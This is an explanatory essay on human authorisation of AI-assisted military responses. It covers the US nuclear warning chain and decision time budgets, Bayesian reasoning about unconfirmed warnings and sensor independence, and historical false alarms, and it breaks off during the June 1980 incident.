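# Human authorisation of AI-assisted military responses under time pressure

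## From warning to response: the steps, the people and the time

On the evening of 14 March 1980, American sensors detected Soviet missiles launched from the Kuril Islands, one of which might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Duty officers at the Pentagon and at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning headquarters, opened a conference to judge the threat. According to a record at the National Security Archive, they closed it after five minutes, once they knew the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union.

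Armed forces face this kind of problem wherever a threat can arrive faster than anyone can check it. *Authorisation* is a decision to allow a military response, made by a person with the authority to do so. The *sign-off chain* is the sequence of people and systems that a warning passes through before that decision. It usually starts as an *unconfirmed warning*, which is a report of an attack or threat that no independent source has yet supported. A *false alarm* is a warning of a threat that does not exist. The Kuril warning was a false alarm because the missiles, although real, never threatened North America. A *miss* is a real threat that nobody reports, or that nobody acts on in time.

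Software now does part of the work along the chain. A *decision-support system* gathers, ranks or interprets information for a person who decides. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, it acts by itself unless a person stops it. The two arrangements can look alike on a control-room screen, but if the operator hesitates, the weapon fires only in the on-the-loop arrangement.

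### The steps of the chain

The American nuclear chain has the fullest public record, so it is the model here. Pentagon documents divide nuclear command into separate functions, but Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, warn that these blur together in a crisis, as people work under time pressure and try to reconcile conflicting inputs.

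The first step is detection. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile itself in the middle of its flight. People place and maintain the sensors, but the monitoring is automatic. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's American systems as semi-automated and suggests AI could help check the sensors by spotting the odd patterns in the readings that a failing instrument produces.

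A person or a machine then has to classify the signal. In 1980 the warning system compared each infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. Hart and Goldwater (1980) pointed out in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, their report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signatures. A detector sensitive enough never to miss a launch will also flag many other events, and the two senators called the balance between missed launches and false alarms a continuing problem. Machine learning is starting to be used for this step. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

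Older, rule-based software applies criteria that a person wrote and always gives the same output for the same input. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that a machine-learning system instead classifies an object as a missile according to how closely it resembles the objects labelled as missiles in its training data. The system is therefore least reliable when a launch is unlike any in that data, and a clever attacker would try to produce such a launch.

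Fusion combines data from the different sources. The American system relies on dual phenomenology, the use of two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Sunlight on a cloud may cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor but not in a radar, so agreement between the two is much stronger evidence than two readings from one kind of sensor. Older, rule-based AI already helps combine early-warning data from several command centres, according to *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of an expert workshop.

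In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, was seeking bids for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Defense News, the software should merge live video, satellite imagery, radar, location data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It should show a result within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It would produce a stream of alerts, each with a confidence score. These may go to an analyst who must approve, to a person who can only intervene, or straight into an automated workflow.

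The solicitation describes what the buyer wants, and no product has yet been shown to deliver it. Its terms still raise two issues for anyone designing an approval step. First, the same product is meant to serve all three arrangements, so whether a human is in the loop or on it would depend on how each command sets it up. Second, a single score can hide whether different kinds of sensor agree, which dual phenomenology was designed to show. An officer who sees "90 per cent" instead of separate infrared and radar tracks does not know whether two sensors agreed or one gave a high-confidence reading.

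### Assessment and the warning conferences

Assessment asks whether the missile threatens anyone. In the Cold War procedure that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes, NORAD's command director spoke at once to the sensor sites while the Pentagon linked the main command posts in a conference call. Hart and Goldwater set out three levels of conference, each with more senior people on the line:

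- A *missile display conference* brought together the duty officers at the command posts to evaluate the sensor data. It ended when NORAD's commander judged that the data showed a threat to North America or showed none.
- A *threat assessment conference* added senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. It examined the nature of the threat and directed first steps to help the forces survive.
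- A *missile attack conference* brought in all senior personnel, including the president.

Few warnings reached the upper levels. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, or about eight possible threats a month. Only four occasions reached the level of threat assessment, two of them because of faults inside the warning system. By the time of the senators' report in October 1980, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. The system of conferences kept almost all doubtful warnings away from the president, but it also meant that a president called into a missile attack conference would be taking part in one for the first time.

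Commanders began taking precautions before the conferences had finished. On the night of the Kuril launches, the bomber command changed its readiness at 21:30, two minutes before the threat assessment conference opened, and the president's emergency command aircraft had begun to roll by 21:32. Commanders can take such steps without presidential authorisation because they can reverse them, though an adversary who sees them may draw its own conclusions. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, argues that in AI-assisted warning, machines can flag and classify activity in seconds, but people take much longer to judge what the other side intends, and they often need less confidence to respond than to interpret.

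The present-day procedure still passes warnings upward, but it adds a deadline. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), a minute-by-minute reconstruction by a former missile launch officer, the warning teams must state their confidence that missiles threaten North America about four minutes after launch. They rate it as none, medium or high. If it is medium or high, the matter goes to the president.

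### From the briefing to the last chance of recall

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch authority, bases its account of the briefing on descriptions from officials. Increasingly senior people join an emergency conference until, if necessary, staff connect the president; in a massive surprise attack, staff would skip the intermediate ranks. The head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, would probably present the strike options, which planners prepared long before and which a military aide carries near the president at all times. Public reporting does not make clear whether AI that writes text or recommends actions has any place in American nuclear briefings. The direction is clearer in conventional targeting. In the ICRC study, Arthur Holland Michel warns that one system can combine several analyses, each of which people used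 to take part in, into a single proposed plan that the human can only approve or reject.

Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the emergency conference becomes a formal *nuclear decision conference*. The president alone decides whether to order a launch, however many people are on the call. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs takes part to authenticate the order but has no say in whether to give it. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that one chairman described himself as part of the chain of communication but not of the chain of command for a launch. According to Blair, the other advisers stay silent unless the president asks for their views.

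American policy keeps AI out of this step. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends that commitment to the earlier steps, where software already does much of the work, but the policy does not specify what a human in the loop of a data-fusion program would have to do.

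The Pentagon's command centre checks the president's identity against a code, then turns the president's choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and sends it to the launch crews. Knight-Boyle estimates that this takes one minute, and Blair estimates two. Workshop participants suggested that AI could help to verify identities and signals at this stage. Errors can also occur after authorisation, and no approval step catches them. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

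The crews carry out the order. They compare codes in the message with codes from their own safes, set the targets, unlock the missiles and turn their keys. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 silo-based missiles, and any two crews can launch them even if the other three refuse. This arrangement protects well against a launch that the president did not order, but it gives an individual officer who doubts the warning almost no power to stop an ordered launch.

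Silo missiles can launch two minutes after the crews receive the order, and no one can recall or disarm them in flight. In an interactive timeline by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington security organisation, the cut-off comes earlier, because the president cannot countermand the order after sending it. The earlier cut-off is safer to plan around when designing the approval step. Bombers, by contrast, can still turn back in the air, and by Blair's timeline they need eight to twelve hours before they release a weapon.

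### How much time four kinds of response allow

The same steps have to be completed in very different amounts of time. The table shows the total time available for all of them, from the first usable warning to the moment when a response would come too late.

| Response | What sets the clock | Whole interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in defence of a ship | A missile 5 metres above the sea comes over the radar horizon about 28 km away, flying at 280 to 850 metres a second | About 30 to 100 seconds | Assumed speeds and heights |
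| Area air defence | A ballistic missile with a range of 300 km, or an aircraft 150 km away flying at 250 metres a second | About 4 to 10 minutes | Assumed speeds and distances |
| Nuclear retaliation before enemy warheads land | The flight of an intercontinental missile | About 27 to 30 minutes | Blair; Hart and Goldwater |
| Boarding a suspect ship | A cargo ship making 15 knots, 30 to 120 nautical miles from port | About 2 to 8 hours | Assumed speed and distances |

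Only the nuclear figure comes from published estimates. The other three are calculated from round numbers and indicate only orders of magnitude, so times for a real ship or missile battery would need to be measured. The differences are still large enough to matter. No crew can assess, brief, decide and transmit in sequence within 30 seconds, so the captain effectively decides earlier, when the crew sets the weapon to fire automatically. An air-defence commander has minutes, but may have to judge several tracks at once with too few interceptors for all of them. Boarding leaves time to telephone an embassy or send a helicopter to look, and a boarding party can turn back. Lack of time does not explain why a chain of command with hours available would still send its commander an unconfirmed warning to sign.

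### Launch under attack

The nuclear row depends on a policy choice called *launch under attack*, which means firing silo-based missiles after an enemy has launched but before its warheads land. Silos are fixed and the enemy knows where they are, so missiles left in them may not survive. American planners built the option so that the country could respond before losing most of its nuclear forces, their command system and perhaps the president.

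Objections to this option date back almost to its introduction. In a critique published by the National Security Archive (2019), Carter administration officials accepted that a president could decide on retaliation within a few minutes, but argued that policy should never require it. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a foreign-policy research institute, published a proposal to "decide under attack" instead, with the president able to order a delayed response. Its argument is that haste increases the risk of both failing to answer a real attack and launching a nuclear response to a false warning.

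Blair's timeline suggests that the United States would lose less by waiting than the phrase "use them or lose them" implies. American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, which is after the first Russian warheads have landed. On those figures, waiting could mean losing the silo missiles, but the United States could still retaliate with its submarines. The better argument for speed is that submarines need an order, and an attack might kill the person who can give it. The flying command posts exist for that case, so the case for waiting depends on how reliable they are.

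### A time budget for one decision

The following time budget starts with 27 minutes, the early end of Blair's range for when the first Russian warheads would land after launch. It subtracts the time for each step that must happen before the last missile leaves its silo. Entries marked "sourced" come from Blair's timeline.

| Step | Minutes used | Minutes left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile flight to earliest impact | – | 27 | Sourced |
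| Satellite detects the exhaust | 1 | 26 | Sourced |
| Warning teams assess and report their confidence | 3 | 23 | Sourced |
| Staff reach the president and available advisers | 5 | 18 | Sourced, longest case |
| STRATCOM briefs the threat and the options | 1 | 17 | Sourced |
| President states a choice and proves identity | 0.5 | 16.5 | Sourced |
| Pentagon staff take over the order | 0.5 | 16 | Assumed, to fill a gap in the timeline |
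| Pentagon formats and sends the order | 2 | 14 | Sourced |
| Crews check the order, set targets and unlock | 2 | 12 | Sourced |
| Missiles leave their silos in sequence | 5 | **7** | Sourced |

Seven minutes remain to decide, from minute 10 to minute 17. The budget also assumes that the steps run one after another and that every silo missile must be clear before the first warhead lands.

Other estimates vary widely. NTI's interactive timeline gives the president two or three minutes at best, Knight-Boyle reports expert estimates of less than ten, and an NTI issue brief gives at most twelve. Much of the variation comes from different assumptions about the early steps. If staff reach the president in one minute instead of five, the president has eleven minutes instead of seven. All these figures are for the favourable case of a long flight from Russia. Missiles from a submarine off the American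 coast would arrive sooner, and Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles to escape detection for their whole flight.

The two longest steps, at five minutes each, are connecting people to the call and launching missiles from their silos. Updating a display in two seconds instead of five shortens neither step. Whether AI elsewhere in the chain gives leaders more or less time depends largely on how they use any minutes it saves.

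Suppose the warning teams need two more minutes, perhaps because a radar operator disagrees with a confidence score. The later steps involving the codes, the crews and the silos still take as long as before, so the president has five minutes to decide instead of seven. A delay equal to 7 per cent of the missile's flight time therefore cuts the time for deciding by 29 per cent.

The effect of a delay depends as much on which step it falls in as on its length. In Blair's timeline, ground radars confirm the attack between minute 10 and minute 15, while the president is already deliberating. If confirmation arrives at minute 15, the president has two minutes left to use it. A two-minute delay in the first satellite assessment does not shorten that time, but the same delay in assessing the radar data uses all of it. A president who insists on saving the silo missiles then has to authorise a nuclear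 launch on an unconfirmed warning.

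## How much an unconfirmed warning proves

A president who authorises retaliation before the radar data arrive is relying on satellites alone. How much a satellite warning proves depends on the satellites' accuracy and on the *base rate*, which is how often attacks happen in that kind of situation, leaving the warning aside. If attacks are very rare, even an excellent detector can give more false alarms than true ones, because it has far more chances to give a false one.

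### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule combines a base rate with new evidence. It is simplest with odds: a chance of 1 in 10,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 9,999. For a warning, the rule is:

odds after the warning = odds before it × detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate

- The *odds before* are the base rate, written as odds.
- The *detection rate* is the share of real attacks that set off a warning.
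- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of occasions without an attack that set one off anyway.
- The *odds after* are the odds that an attack is under way, given the warning.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, the detection rate is 99 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent. A warning then multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 (99 divided by 0.1). The odds rise from 1:9,999 to roughly 1:10, which is a probability of about 9 per cent.

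Counting cases gives the same answer. In ten million occasions there are 1,000 attacks, and the sensor detects 990 of them. It also gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the 9,999,000 occasions without an attack, or 9,999 times. Of the 10,989 warnings that reach the duty officer, only 990 are real.

The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of warnings that are false. In this example the first is 0.1 per cent and the second is 91 per cent. A buyer also needs to ask what counts as an occasion. A rate of 0.1 per cent means about one false alarm every three years if an occasion is a day, but five a day if it is a radar track and the radar follows 5,000 tracks a day. The base rate has to use the same unit as the false-alarm rate.

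### Independent confirmation

If a second sensor with the same rates also gives a warning, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 990, to about 98 to 1, which is a probability of about 99 per cent.

That calculation assumes that a false alarm from the first sensor makes one from the second no more likely. Suppose instead that when the first sensor gives a false alarm, the second has a 50 per cent chance of giving one too. The second warning then only doubles the odds, and the two warnings together raise the probability to about 16 per cent. Each sensor is still as accurate on its own, and the officer sees the same two warnings in both cases.

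*Independent confirmation* is support for a warning from a second source that would not be affected by whatever fault might have caused the first. The United States seeks it through dual phenomenology, which pairs infrared sensors with radar. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, describes dual phenomenology as a requirement that two different sources confirm an incoming missile before the United States retaliates. The president can still order a launch on less evidence.

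In the example, requiring both sensors to report an attack raises the share of attacks missed only from 1 to 2 per cent, while reducing false alarms from one in a thousand occasions to one in a million. Adjusting a single sensor cannot achieve this, because making it less sensitive to reduce false alarms also makes it miss more attacks.

Two sensors of the same kind support a warning less strongly than two of different kinds. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted 2011 manual on missile warning, which newer rules may have replaced. For warnings to forces in a region, the manual gives satellite coverage its top rating only where two infrared satellites can see the same area. The second viewpoint helps to locate the missile and guards against a fault in one satellite. But if one satellite misidentifies an explosion on the ground as rocket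 exhaust, the other may too.

The absence of a warning from a second sensor is also evidence. In the example, it cuts the probability of an attack from 9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, but only if the sensor was in a position to detect the missile. Under the 2011 manual, a system could be rated "green" while covering as little as 75 per cent of the threatened area, so a green rating does not show that the radar was covering the right area.

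The radar may also not have had time to confirm the warning. In a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) put the second detection three to seven minutes after the first, earlier than in Blair's timeline. For a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight, the slowest case left two and a half minutes before impact, so a president who waited for independent confirmation would have had no time to launch before the missile hit.

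### How merging sources can count one twice

The American warning network sends the same message over a fast path and over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. According to Hayes, software deletes the second copy so that the receiving centre processes the message only once. This is fairly easy when the two copies match.

Double counting becomes harder to avoid when software rewrites its sources. Suppose a satellite detects a flash of heat, an intelligence centre reports the detection, and a language model summarises the report. A fusion program then receives both the satellite track and the summary, which have no wording in common. If the program treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 990 twice and displays a probability of 99 per cent, when the evidence supports only 9 per cent. The threat-synthesis software that the Pentagon is seeking would face this problem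 because its inputs include both sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports, according to Defense News. To avoid double counting, the program needs each item's *provenance*, a record of where it came from and what people or AI did to it.

A fault further along the chain can also affect data from independent sources. Hart and Goldwater found that in June 1980 a failed circuit in one NORAD communications device sent false missile counts to two other command posts while the sensors detected nothing. NORAD staff told the senators that computers or communications equipment might transmit false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before that month.

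Machine learning adds another possible shared fault. If one model classifies both the infrared and the radar data, a flaw in its training can produce the same error in both. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. That would help against bad training data, but algorithms that all read data from one faulty satellite would still depend on a single source. Generative models can also invent content, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists among the risks of using AI in nuclear warning. A summary that falsely said "confirmed by radar" would be especially dangerous, because an approver would be waiting for that confirmation.

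### How probable an attack must be before acting

No single probability is high enough for every response. The right threshold depends on what each kind of error would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, L(false) the loss from responding to a threat that does not exist, and L(miss) the extra loss from failing to respond to a real one. The expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × L(false), and the expected loss from holding back is p × L(miss). Acting is better when:

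p × L(miss) > (1 − p) × L(false)

Adding p × L(false) to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two losses gives:

p > L(false) ÷ (L(false) + L(miss))

The ratios in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how far apart the thresholds can be.

| Decision | If the threat does not exist | If it is real and nobody responds | Assumed ratio of losses | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire an interceptor at what may be empty sky | One wasted interceptor | A missile may hit a base or a town | 1 to 99 | 1% |
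| Fire a missile at an unidentified aircraft | The deaths of everyone aboard | The aircraft may sink a ship | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Retaliate with nuclear weapons before impact | A nuclear war begun by mistake | The silo missiles are lost, but submarines can still retaliate | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

In the worked example, a single warning means a 9 per cent probability of a real attack, which would justify firing the interceptor but neither of the other responses. Two independent warnings from excellent sensors raise the probability to 99 per cent, which would justify firing at the aircraft but not nuclear retaliation.

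In the nuclear row, L(miss) excludes the deaths caused by warheads already in flight, because retaliation does not stop them. It includes only the difference between retaliating now and retaliating later with whatever forces survive. Someone who doubts that the submarines would ever receive an order, or who thinks hesitation would weaken deterrence, will put L(miss) higher and accept a lower threshold.

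The thresholds in the other two rows can also change. Defense News describes a perpetual shortage of interceptors such as those of the Patriot system. If a wasted interceptor has a one-in-ten chance of leaving a later missile unopposed, the first threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. If an attacking aircraft would hit the ship only one time in four, L(miss) falls to a quarter and the second threshold rises to 80 per cent. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. If waiting two more minutes would bring independent radar data and do little harm, it may be better than acting or deciding not to act.

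The 2011 manual contains similar reasoning. Its policy of "assured" warning, quoted by Hayes, puts speed first for forces within range of short-flight missiles and accepts more false reports. Warning of an attack on the United States must be unambiguous, but the same satellites and ground stations provide both kinds of warning. An alert good enough to send soldiers into shelters may therefore be far too weak to support a nuclear decision, and an officer who receives it needs to know which purpose it serves.

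### What a confidence score can mean

The thresholds are useful only if someone can estimate *p*. AI systems often attach a confidence score to each alert. Comparing this score directly with the threshold works only if the system's scores are *calibrated*, meaning that events given 90 per cent confidence happen 90 per cent of the time.

To check this, an analyst collects every alert with a score of about 90 per cent and counts how many were real. If the score is accurate, the count for 100 such alerts will usually fall between 84 and 96 because of chance. Air defenders who track many aircraft a day can collect that many cases, but the analyst has no cases of nuclear attack on the United States. There have also been too few nuclear crises to train such systems well, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*,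 a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

Simulated attacks do not fill the gap, because a score can depend on how common attacks are in the test. Suppose half the cases in a simulation are attacks. The odds before any warning are then even, and a score of 99.9 per cent is correct after one warning from the example sensor. If the actual chance of attack is 1 in 10,000, the same warning supports a probability of 9 per cent. Software that was perfectly calibrated in testing could therefore be badly wrong in service.

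Engineers can check some of the steps against real launches, because countries test missiles regularly. Marsh reported that NORAD used live launches to evaluate its system even when intelligence had identified them as tests. Engineers could use such launches to check whether a 90 per cent score for "this is a ballistic missile" is right nine times in ten, but not to check a score for "this is an attack", which also depends on what the other country intends.

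In Marsh's account, NORAD's commander reported high confidence when more than one family of sensors had confirmed the threat. An officer could check this on the spot by asking which sensors had detected something. A single score from a fusion program would replace that rule with a number that nobody can verify in the case of a nuclear attack.

### How often the alarms have sounded

The best public counts are NORAD figures reported by Marsh. They cover display conferences, which command posts called to evaluate possible threats, and threat assessment conferences, which were more serious.

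| Year | Possible threats evaluated | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |
| **Total** | **999** | **6** |

On average, the command posts evaluated a possible threat every two and a half days, and fewer than 1 in 100 reached the next level. Marsh attributed the sixfold rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the rise does not prove that the equipment was getting worse.

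The six serious cases also differ in kind. Marsh treated them all as false alarms in which the sensor sites had seen no launch. Hart and Goldwater's list of the four from 1979 and 1980 contradicts this, because two began with real objects: a rocket body falling out of orbit and the Soviet missiles fired from the Kuril Islands. Any rate for one type of fault therefore rests on very few events.

The counts also do not provide the numbers needed for Bayes' rule. Nobody can measure the detection rate without a real attack, or calculate a false-alarm rate from 999 alarms without knowing on how many occasions a false alarm could have occurred. The public record is even thinner for other countries. Podvig (2025), a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, describes documentary evidence on accidents as almost non-existent, with most information coming from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

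### Models of accidental nuclear war

Marsh treated the six conferences as a rate of one false alarm a year and used that rate to estimate how long the United States could expect to go before an accidental nuclear war. If the president would launch on a warning from one family of sensors (which she called launch on warning), the expected time could be as short as a year. It could also be much longer, because a false alarm would have to last long enough to persuade the president.

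She then required warnings from two families of sensors. For a land-based missile with a 30-minute flight, she allowed three minutes to launch the response, so the second false alarm had to come within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the probability of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year. The expected wait for such a pair of false alarms is therefore 19,467 years, or 58,400 for a submarine missile.

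Nearly all of that reassurance comes from the assumption that false alarms are independent. If 1 in 100 had a cause that triggered both families of sensors, a double false alarm would happen about once a century. If half did, as in the worked example, it would happen every two years. The six cases are too few to show which figure is closer to the true share. The model also leaves out any rise in false alarms during a crisis.

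*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) reached a far more alarming result from NORAD's data. It estimated that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. The estimate treats an alarm as dangerous if staff cannot resolve it before the time to launch runs out, so it includes the hundreds of display conferences as well as the six serious ones.

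A rough calculation shows that the chance of resolving an alarm in time depends heavily on the type of missile it resembles. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21 possible threats. Suppose staff take three and a half minutes on average to resolve each one, with shorter times more common than longer ones (an exponential distribution). If every alarm looked like a land-based missile and left 20 minutes to decide, the chance that at least one would still be unresolved at the deadline would be about 6 per cent. If every alarm looked like a submarine-launched missile and left just over three minutes, about eight of the 21 would still be unresolved at the deadline.

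The times in that calculation are central values from the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, who built a more detailed model of war between the United States and Russia. Their main article, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), breaks the path to war into steps: a false alarm occurs, officials judge it serious enough for the leader, and the leader decides to launch. In calm periods, two families of sensors must agree in the model, while in a crisis an unresolved alarm from one can be enough. The researchers assume that Russian procedures work much like American ones, and they still use the alarm counts from 1977 to 1983.

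The hardest number to estimate is the chance that a leader would launch on a mistaken warning. For calm periods, there was one relevant case, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. The model uses a range of values for these periods that averages one in three. For crises there was no relevant case, so the model treats every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which averages one in two. These figures reflect how little anyone knows, and the model's estimates of the annual probability of war depend on them. Another version of the model assumes that leaders never launch during calm periods.

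Comparisons between policies may be more reliable than the totals. In the model, the risk falls if each country keeps its submarines further from the other's coast, according to a summary from IEET, a technology-ethics institute. That agrees with the rough calculation, since distance gives staff more minutes to resolve an alarm.

### When the base rate rises and nobody knows it

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented, and the true rate would be higher in a crisis, when a real attack is most likely. This is a serious objection to treating a lone warning as probably false. Experts cannot supply the right figure either. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman found that the possible failure rates of nuclear deterrence ranged so widely that even an estimate to the nearest factor of ten might help. The table uses the same sensors as the worked example and changes only the base rate.

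| Chance of attack before any warning | One warning | Two independent warnings | Two warnings, half of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 49% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 95% |

At 1 in 100, a single warning is probably true. A ship's captain who dismissed it because most warnings are false would be making a mistake, and a procedure written for peacetime could lead the captain to make it.

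But a crisis can also raise the false-alarm rate, because forces move, operators watch for smaller signs, and procedures may loosen. In peacetime, operators of the regional warning system described by Hayes had to take two actions to release a missile message, but in a crisis their site commander could let them do it with one. If the false-alarm rate rises tenfold, to 1 per cent, and the base rate is 1 in 100, the probability that a single warning is real is 50 per cent instead of 91.

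Counting the crisis twice is also a danger. Barrett and colleagues' appendix quotes Blair's account of Cold War practice, in which NORAD gave strategic intelligence, satellites and radar equal weight, and positive signs from any two justified high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence was already positive, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it. Tension and a broken radar could therefore produce high confidence even if no sensor had detected a missile.

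Intelligence belongs in the calculation as part of the base rate. Raising the chance of attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 multiplies the odds by about 100, whereas a warning from the example sensor multiplies them by 990. Giving the intelligence the same weight as the warning would therefore overstate it about tenfold. An officer who had already raised the base rate because of the crisis would also be counting the same intelligence twice if they treated it as confirmation.

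A planner who cannot estimate the prior chance of an attack can still work out how high it would have to be to justify a response. With a nuclear threshold of 99.9 per cent, two independent warnings would be enough if that chance was at least about 1 in 1,000. If the sensors share half their false alarms, it would have to be at least about 1 in 3. To meet the threshold on one warning, a president would need to have put the chance of an attack at about 1 in 2 or higher before the warning came.

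## Nuclear false alarms and what stopped them

In five of the best-known nuclear false alarms, between 1962 and 1995, officers stopped the alarm by telephoning another command post, checking whether the radars had detected anything, or deciding that no enemy would start a war with five missiles. They did not work out odds. Declassified American documents cover the two NORAD alarms almost minute by minute, but accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases rest mostly on what participants said years later.

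### The submarine B-59, October 1962

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were pursuing the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. The Soviet submarines on this mission had suffered extreme heat and equipment breakdowns, according to the National Security Archive (2012). That night B-59 had to surface to charge its batteries.

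Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was on board. In 1997 he gave his only public account, which the National Security Archive later published in English. He described planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on, more than 300 rounds of cannon fire, and destroyers cutting across the submarine's path. The lights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that a captain in that position might have dived instinctively, and that once the submarine had dived, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or around it.

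The warning in this case was what the captain saw and heard. He had a minute or two to interpret it and no time to consult Moscow.

Accounts differ on what Savitsky did next. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that he believed war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

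Ketov was not on B-59. Vadim Orlov, whose account first made the incident public, was on board but not on the tower. Peace News, a campaign magazine, compared Orlov's account with those of two other B-59 officers and found that all three said the order to prepare the torpedo came before the submarine surfaced. The timing matters because the captain could only hear explosions while submerged, but could also see the signals once he was on the tower. Arkhipov's talk does not settle the timing because he avoided discussing nuclear weapons and his own role.

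Peace News also reports that Savitsky needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire. Ketov described no vote, though popular retellings often say that Arkhipov's vote prevented the launch. In Ketov's version, a blocked stairway delayed Savitsky, and a colleague with a better view persuaded him not to fire.

### The test scenario, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a mass Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. A National Security Archive headline puts the number of missiles at 1,400. The display showed a convincing pattern, which *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes as an attack designed to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

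A simulated attack had appeared on the live warning display because software being used to test NORAD's computers had transferred to it. Engineers could not reproduce the transfer. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for it.

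Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received the memo from his military assistant, Odom, in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions in less than a minute, because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. The satellites and radars were both working. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way.

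A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. By then, precautions had begun. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that no American nuclear forces had raised their alert level.

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly troubled by press reports that nobody had told America's leaders at the time. American officials considered it a success to keep a false warning from reaching the president, but to the Soviet leadership it looked like a loss of control.

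### The faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles.

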